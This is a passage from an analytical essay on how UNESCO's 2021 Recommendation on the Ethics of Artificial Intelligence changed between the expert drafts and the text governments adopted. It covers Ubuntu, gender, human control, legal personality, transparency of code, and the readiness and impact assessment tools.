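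This is unusual language for a UN document, and in 2021 the UK asked where it came from. In its report, UNESCO answered that it came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. The answer cites three African scholars. Moeketsi Letseka translates the idea as "a human being is a human being because of other human beings", and John Mbiti as "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". Mogobe Ramose adds that individuals and communities cannot pursue their purposes without recognising that they depend on each other. On this view, I must actively acknowledge your humanity before I can affirm my own. The answer cites no Asian source, so the African origin is much better documented than the Asian one.

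*The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* describes Ubuntu as starting from collective morals instead of individual ethics, which would change some judgements about AI. Ubuntu favours sharing over competition, and so an equitable distribution of AI's benefits. Under Ubuntu, people should be open with members of their own group, but the group as a whole should have stronger privacy protection. The experts included a similar idea, collective privacy, but the governments removed it.

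The value of living in harmony is most useful where AI harms relationships without clearly violating anyone's rights. Suppose a company's recommendation system shows each user lawful material that they enjoy, and over several years two communities come to distrust each other. It may be hard to find an individual whose rights the company has infringed, but the system has plainly fallen short of this value.

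A government can also accuse its critics of disturbing harmony. The September wording did little to prevent this, since it called for "non-conflictual" relations "tending towards consensus with others". In the adopted text, the governments kept the central idea of Ubuntu but made the value harder to use against dissent. They replaced consensus with care for others, removed "harmony" from the value's name, and required the value to be consistent with human rights. They added freedom and autonomous decision-making to the things that AI should not undermine. They also reworded the sentence about being diminished in positive terms, to say that the whole thrives when all its parts can thrive.

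### Defining AI

The experts accepted UNESCO's advice not to fix a definition, but they still had to describe the subject. The working document offered two examples. COMEST's 2019 study referred to machines that imitate functions of human intelligence, such as perception, reasoning and even creative work. The European Commission's white paper called AI a collection of technologies combining data, algorithms and computing power. UNESCO thought this description could be criticized because one can imagine AI that does not need all three.

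The experts described AI systems as systems that process information in a way resembling intelligent behaviour, which is closer to COMEST's description. They kept this wording in September and added reasoning to the list of typical abilities. They also widened the life cycle of AI systems to include trade and financing, which brings investors within the definition of AI actors.

A smaller change may reflect a disagreement about machine minds. In May, the experts wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", but that "this is not yet the case". In September, they replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and deleted that qualification. Agency is easier to discuss in a policy document because one can talk about AI taking over decisions without settling whether it has experiences.

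The governments argued over whether AI systems are technological or "socio-technological". On the second view, the people and organisations around the software are part of the system, so examining the code alone would miss some of the causes of harm. The April session left the paragraph in brackets, the usual mark for wording that is not agreed. In June the governments deleted the adjective and referred only to "AI systems", to cover the broadest range. This set the dispute aside without resolving it, because the next few lines of the adopted text still call AI systems "information-processing technologies".

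### Gender

In April 2020, UNESCO proposed making gender equality a separate principle. In their May text, the experts instead spread measures for women across the policy actions on diversity, jobs, education and research. These measures included mentors, protection from harassment and training programmes.

In the September draft, the experts brought the gender provisions together in their own policy area and made them more demanding. Under it, states should set aside public money for gender-related schemes, include a gender action plan in their digital policies and consider the effects on women in every ethical impact assessment. The experts also named specific gaps that AI should not widen, including those in pay, senior positions and unpaid care work. Gender never became a principle, but this was arguably a better result for its supporters, because it is easier to check whether a state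 has set aside money than whether it is committed to equality.

The governments discussed gender at length and kept the emphasis on women and girls, who face particular difficulties in AI. In June 2021, Russia reopened the question because it was uncomfortable with the term "gender diversity". It proposed replacing the term with "gender equality" or adding "boys and men". The other states refused, and Russia put on record its concern that not all countries recognise the concept.

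In September the experts had listed sexual orientation and gender identity among the characteristics that do not affect a person's dignity. Governments could not agree on the list in April, when the plenary rejected a working group's version, but they returned to that version during the consultations and approved it. The approved list includes gender, race and colour but omits sexual orientation and gender identity, which only the closing phrase "any other grounds" can now cover. UNESCO's report does not identify the disputed items, but these two are the obvious candidates.

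The gender policy area still made the Recommendation unusual. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) compared the main international texts on AI and found that the OECD's recommendation mentions gender once, while the two documents from the G7's Hiroshima process never mention it explicitly. UNESCO's text gives gender a prominent place and leaves less room for interpretation. Cupać also found that AI governance texts in general lack strong enforcement and pay limited attention to how gender combines with other disadvantages, an issue the Montreal workshops had asked the experts to address.

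## Disputes over human control, transparency and what states must do

The experts strengthened much of the text over the summer of 2020. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO's Secretariat told the Internet Governance Forum that the text's "very strong language" was one result of the consultations. In 2021 the governments kept or widened most of the limits on AI systems, but they removed some of the strongest demands on themselves.

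| Issue | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Humans may have to "share control" with AI | Humans may have to "rely on" AI | Humans may "choose to rely on" AI |
| Life-and-death decisions | No specific rule | A human makes the final decision | Same, and also for decisions that are hard to reverse |
| Legal personality for AI | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
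| Aim of safety research | Avoiding "catastrophic harms" | No stated aim | No stated aim |
| Code and datasets | Transparency does not usually include sharing them | It may require sharing them if serious harm to human rights is foreseen | It may require sharing them if there is a serious threat to human rights |
| Knowing that an algorithm was used | No specific rule | A right | People "should be fully informed" |
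| International legal framework | States "should consider" one | States "should develop and implement" one | No such provision |

### Human control

In paragraph 28 of the May text, the experts accepted that people might sometimes have to "share control with AI systems for reasons of efficacy". In September they changed "share control with" to "rely on" (paragraph 36). The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients a nurse sees first, and a patient dies waiting. If the nurse and the software shared control, the hospital could argue that the software was partly at fault, whereas if the nurse only relied on it, all the fault lies with people and organisations.

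The new wording does less to protect human control itself. Both versions let humans "cede control in limited contexts", and a nurse who relies on software may well check it less than one who shares the work with it. But the governments' version says that humans "choose" to rely on AI, which at least makes clear that someone made that decision and can be held accountable for it.

The experts made a more substantial change in paragraph 26, adding that "final human determination should apply" to life-and-death decisions. They also wanted humans to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, and they added "weaponization" to the list of ethical issues that AI raises.

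Global Partners Digital objected in April 2021 that life-and-death decisions were too narrow a category. It wanted a human to have the final say, or at least to be available, whenever an AI system's decision seriously affects someone's human rights, as in criminal sentencing. For less serious decisions, where this might not be feasible, it still wanted oversight and accountability.

The governments partly addressed this. In the text UNESCO adopted, the rule also covers decisions that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. That should include most prison sentences, since a court cannot give back time served. The governments also wrote that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which limits states as well as companies. They were more cautious about weapons, and replaced "weaponization" with "dual use", the term for technology with both civil and military applications.

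The rule is hard to apply to fast systems. A car's automatic brakes may have to act in a fraction of a second, with lives at stake and no time to ask the driver. Read literally, paragraph 26 forbids this, unless the decision to install the brakes counts as the human determination. In paragraph 36 the governments said that life-and-death decisions should not be ceded to AI "as a rule", which allows exceptions, but they left this qualification out of paragraph 26. Neither they nor the experts specified how much time or information the human needs, so an official who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds could claim to comply.

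### Responsibility and legal personality

In both drafts (paragraph 94 in May, 68 in September), the experts opposed giving AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued. They opposed it because they wanted responsibility always to lie with a human being or an existing legal entity.

If a delivery robot with legal personality injured a pedestrian, its manufacturer could argue that the pedestrian should sue the robot, which would own nothing unless somebody had given it money or insurance. The manufacturer would keep the profits from its robots and avoid the cost of the injuries. A state could make sure victims were compensated by making insurance compulsory, but the ban on legal personality is simpler and preserves the incentive for the people who can make the robot safer to do so.

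UNESCO reported "strong consensus" among the governments for keeping the ban because it upheld human oversight. Japan commented that it was important to leave the question open, since there was no international consensus and it might become relevant later.

Japan's objection had merit, particularly against the experts' own draft. The experts had said they wanted to address features of AI "on which there is large international consensus", yet Feinholz described legal responsibility as one of the "yet unresolved issues" on which the text took a firm stance. The governments removed this inconsistency by deleting the words about consensus. The text was also non-binding, so it would not stop Japan from changing its own law.

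In practice, it is harder to decide which person or company is responsible. The experts wanted liability always to be attributable to AI actors, but that term covers everyone from researchers to end-users, so this does not help the pedestrian much. The governments added that liability should correspond to each actor's role, which is still vague but makes it harder to blame a user for a designer's mistake. The adopted text also calls for protecting whistle-blowers, who may be the only people able to show where a fault arose. Russia and Iran put on record that this would be meaningless under their legislation.

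### Long-term risk

The May text mentioned catastrophe once, in paragraph 40, where the experts wanted continuous support for research into the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". They didn't define either phrase, but "long-term AI" presumably meant future systems much more capable than those of 2020.

In September the experts moved safety research to the policy area on governance (paragraph 64), dropped both of the earlier phrases, and described its subject as the "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies". UNESCO gave no reason in the September draft, and its rapporteur's report on the 2021 negotiations does not mention the changes.

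The experts may have cut words only to save space, since paragraph 64 combines the request for safety research with two paragraphs from the May text on transparency research and standards. They may also have thought catastrophe too speculative for a text that needed wide agreement. But they kept their warning about AI's long-term effect on people's sense of agency, so they were not avoiding the distant future altogether.

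The September version is stronger in some ways. In it, the experts directly ask states to support the research and help develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety". They also added a general duty to assess risks and prevent harm wherever people or the environment could be harmed (paragraph 25), which in principle covers catastrophic harm.

However, a government could now meet the request by funding only research into, for example, faults in medical software. Hospitals and manufacturers already have reasons to pay for that. They have much less reason to pay for research into dangers from systems that nobody has built yet, so that research most needed a specific mention. The governments extended the request to businesses but did not restore the lost phrases, and the rapporteur recorded no state asking them to.

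### Transparency and the sharing of code

In May the experts wrote that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets" (paragraph 37). In September they wrote that it may require sharing them "where serious adverse human rights impacts are foreseen" (paragraph 39).

A welfare agency uses an algorithm to decide which claimants to investigate for fraud, and the agency stops their payments during the investigation. The algorithm treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign. Of 10,000 honest claimants, 2,000 have moved several times in the past year, and the algorithm flags 300 of them. It also flags 120 of the other 8,000. The error rate is 15% for honest claimants who move often and 1.5% for the rest.

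Under the May wording, the agency could tell a flagged claimant that her changes of address had raised her score, and she could then prove that the moves were genuine. But the explanation would not show her that people like her are ten times as likely to be wrongly accused. To find that out, somebody would have to examine the records of all the claimants, and probably also the code to see how much weight it gives each move. Under the September wording, her lawyer could cite the Recommendation when asking for the records and the code.

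The lawyer might still fail, because the experts wrote only that transparency "may" require sharing, and an agency that had never looked for harm could say it had foreseen none. The governments partly corrected this by referring to "serious threats" instead of foreseen impacts, so a threat counts whether or not the agency predicted it.

Singapore objected that the provision did not specify who should receive the code or data. It said such a general requirement might therefore infringe privacy and intellectual property rights and compromise cybersecurity. These worries are reasonable in the welfare example, because the records contain claimants' addresses and finances, a private supplier may own the code, and publishing the code might help real fraudsters avoid detection.

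Giving the material to an independent auditor bound by confidentiality would deal with most of this. The experts had already asked for independent data protection authorities and other public bodies to oversee AI in sensitive areas, including welfare (paragraph 63). The governments could have named these bodies as recipients, but they kept the provision on code without saying who should see it.

The experts had written in September that people "have the right to be aware" of algorithmic decisions (paragraph 38). The meeting agreed to drop the word "right" here and for access to information, though not for privacy, to satisfy the states that wanted to keep to the Universal Declaration. Iran wanted states to be informed as well as people, because states are responsible for national security and stability, but the adopted paragraph does not include this.

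Losing the word "right" has a limited effect, because the claimant could not enforce a right using a non-binding text alone. Campaigners and courts could, however, have cited it as a sign that states were coming to recognise one. In other respects the governments gave her more than the experts had. Their version also covers decisions merely "informed by" an algorithm, which matters if the agency says that an official always makes the final decision. Under it, she should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting her rights, and to put her case to a named member of staff who can correct it.

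### The international legal framework

The experts wrote in May that states "should consider" developing an international legal framework (paragraph 89), which a government could do without starting work on one. In September they wrote that states "should develop and implement" one, with special attention to poorer countries (paragraph 85). The change met the UN agencies' request for a bolder call, but the experts did not say what the framework should contain or whether it had to be a treaty.

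The adopted text has no such provision, and the rapporteur did not record why. The request was ambitious at a time when Global Partners Digital saw no prospect of a global AI treaty soon. States that wanted binding rules could also seek them through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe told the Internet Governance Forum that he hoped the organisation would begin negotiating an AI treaty in early 2021.

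The governments stressed that they were not accepting new obligations. At Russia's request, they added that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and many made the same point during the negotiations, according to Global Partners Digital.

The Recommendation's non-binding status also helped protect the rest of the text. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation, most other states replied that this was unnecessary in a non-binding document. They also resisted weakening the passage on businesses too much, partly because they had just added the words "on a voluntary basis". Governments seem to have accepted strong language more easily once they were sure it could not bind them.

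### From the compliance meter to two assessments

In May the experts suggested a "compliance meter" that developers could use to measure how well they followed the Recommendation (paragraph 103). In September they replaced it with an "assessment guide" for all AI actors. They gave no reason in the draft, but a meter would have been difficult to build because UNESCO would have had to settle the trade-off between fairness and privacy, which the experts had left open, to give a developer a single score.

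The experts put more emphasis on two other tools. The first was the ethical impact assessment, which examines a particular AI system. In September they moved it from the last policy action to the first policy area and wrote that states "should" introduce it, where the earlier text had only encouraged them to.

The welfare agency would first ask whether to use an algorithm at all. It would then look for effects on the rights of claimants, including vulnerable groups, and plan how to prevent harm. Outsiders would review the work, the public could read it, and the agency would keep monitoring the algorithm in use. An agency that did this properly would have a good chance of finding the tenfold difference in error rates before it stopped anyone's payments.

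The governments made the assessment less specific. They asked for "frameworks for impact assessments, such as ethical impact assessment", and for openness to the public only "where appropriate". But they wanted developers to broadly test potentially harmful systems before releasing them, and they told public authorities not to use AI that would violate human rights obligations.

The second tool, the readiness assessment, was added in September. UNESCO would develop a method to help each state assess its own readiness in areas such as law, education, science and infrastructure, and reassess it as conditions changed.

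Radwan explained the reasoning to the Internet Governance Forum with a hypothetical requirement that every country educate 1% of its population about AI. Finland, with about 5.5 million people and, by her figures, full literacy, would need to teach roughly 50,000 people who can already read. Egypt, with 100 million people and 70% literacy, would need to teach 1 million, many of whom would first have to learn to read and then to use a computer. Egypt's education budget is also limited, so the money might have to come from basic schooling.

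Egypt could meet the target by choosing only from its about 70 million literate people. But the programme would then help those who already had an education and leave the others further behind, which is the opposite of what the experts wanted. The problem extends beyond Egypt. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

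Radwan's argument is convincing for targets that depend on money, skills or infrastructure, but much weaker for rules about conduct. A welfare agency should not wrongly accuse one group ten times as often as another, whether it is in Helsinki or Cairo, though the agency in Cairo may need more help to detect the disparity.

The experts did not follow the argument consistently. In the same draft, they proposed that UNESCO publish "a comparative index" as part of its reporting on AI ethics policies (paragraph 131), which would presumably have put very different countries on one scale. The governments removed this proposal.

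Radwan called the readiness assessment "a bold step" and hoped that governments would cooperate. Russia, the main objector, said that evaluation was not UNESCO's job, that the monitoring section put too much emphasis on it, and that such an extensive section was premature. It wanted both tools available only "upon request". Many states disagreed, and Gabriela Ramos replied for UNESCO that practical tools and guidance were part of its mandate. The other governments pointed out that they had already limited the help to "interested Member States".

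Russia reserved its position, but it had obtained much of what it wanted. UNESCO cannot use the Recommendation to assess a country that has not shown interest, and the text gives it no mandate to rank those that have.

### How states have used the tools

UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022. Since February 2024 it has also run a network of experts who use them to advise governments, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

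The readiness assessment has spread quickly. UNESCO counted more than 50 countries in the programme when it published Chile's results. By November 2025 the number was over 70, including countries that had not yet finished, according to UNESCO (2025). India released its assessment at a summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

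Much of this depends on outside money. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds projects covering 15 countries, Japan funds projects covering 24, and the European Union funds one covering 18. If none of these overlap, the three donors account for 57 of the roughly 70 countries.

The results support Radwan's point about different starting positions. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44%. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns and cities. Chile's problem was more administrative. Its ministries did not coordinate well on data, and the government lacked information about how technology affected vulnerable groups.

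It is less clear what governments do with the findings. Chile's assessment included recommendations for updating its national AI policy, which is the kind of use the experts had in mind. But the available figures come from UNESCO and only count participating countries. Independent evidence that either tool has changed a law or stopped a harmful system is hard to find. The UN Development Programme runs a separate readiness tool and had completed 26 assessments by July 2026, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). Governments evidently want this sort of advice, but their interest doesn't show that UNESCO's version works.

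The ethical impact assessment has made less visible progress. UNESCO reported in 2025 that it was piloting the tool, together with the readiness assessment, in the 18 countries of the EU-funded project. Only the impact assessment would require someone to inspect a welfare algorithm. A readiness assessment might show that a government has no authority able to do so.
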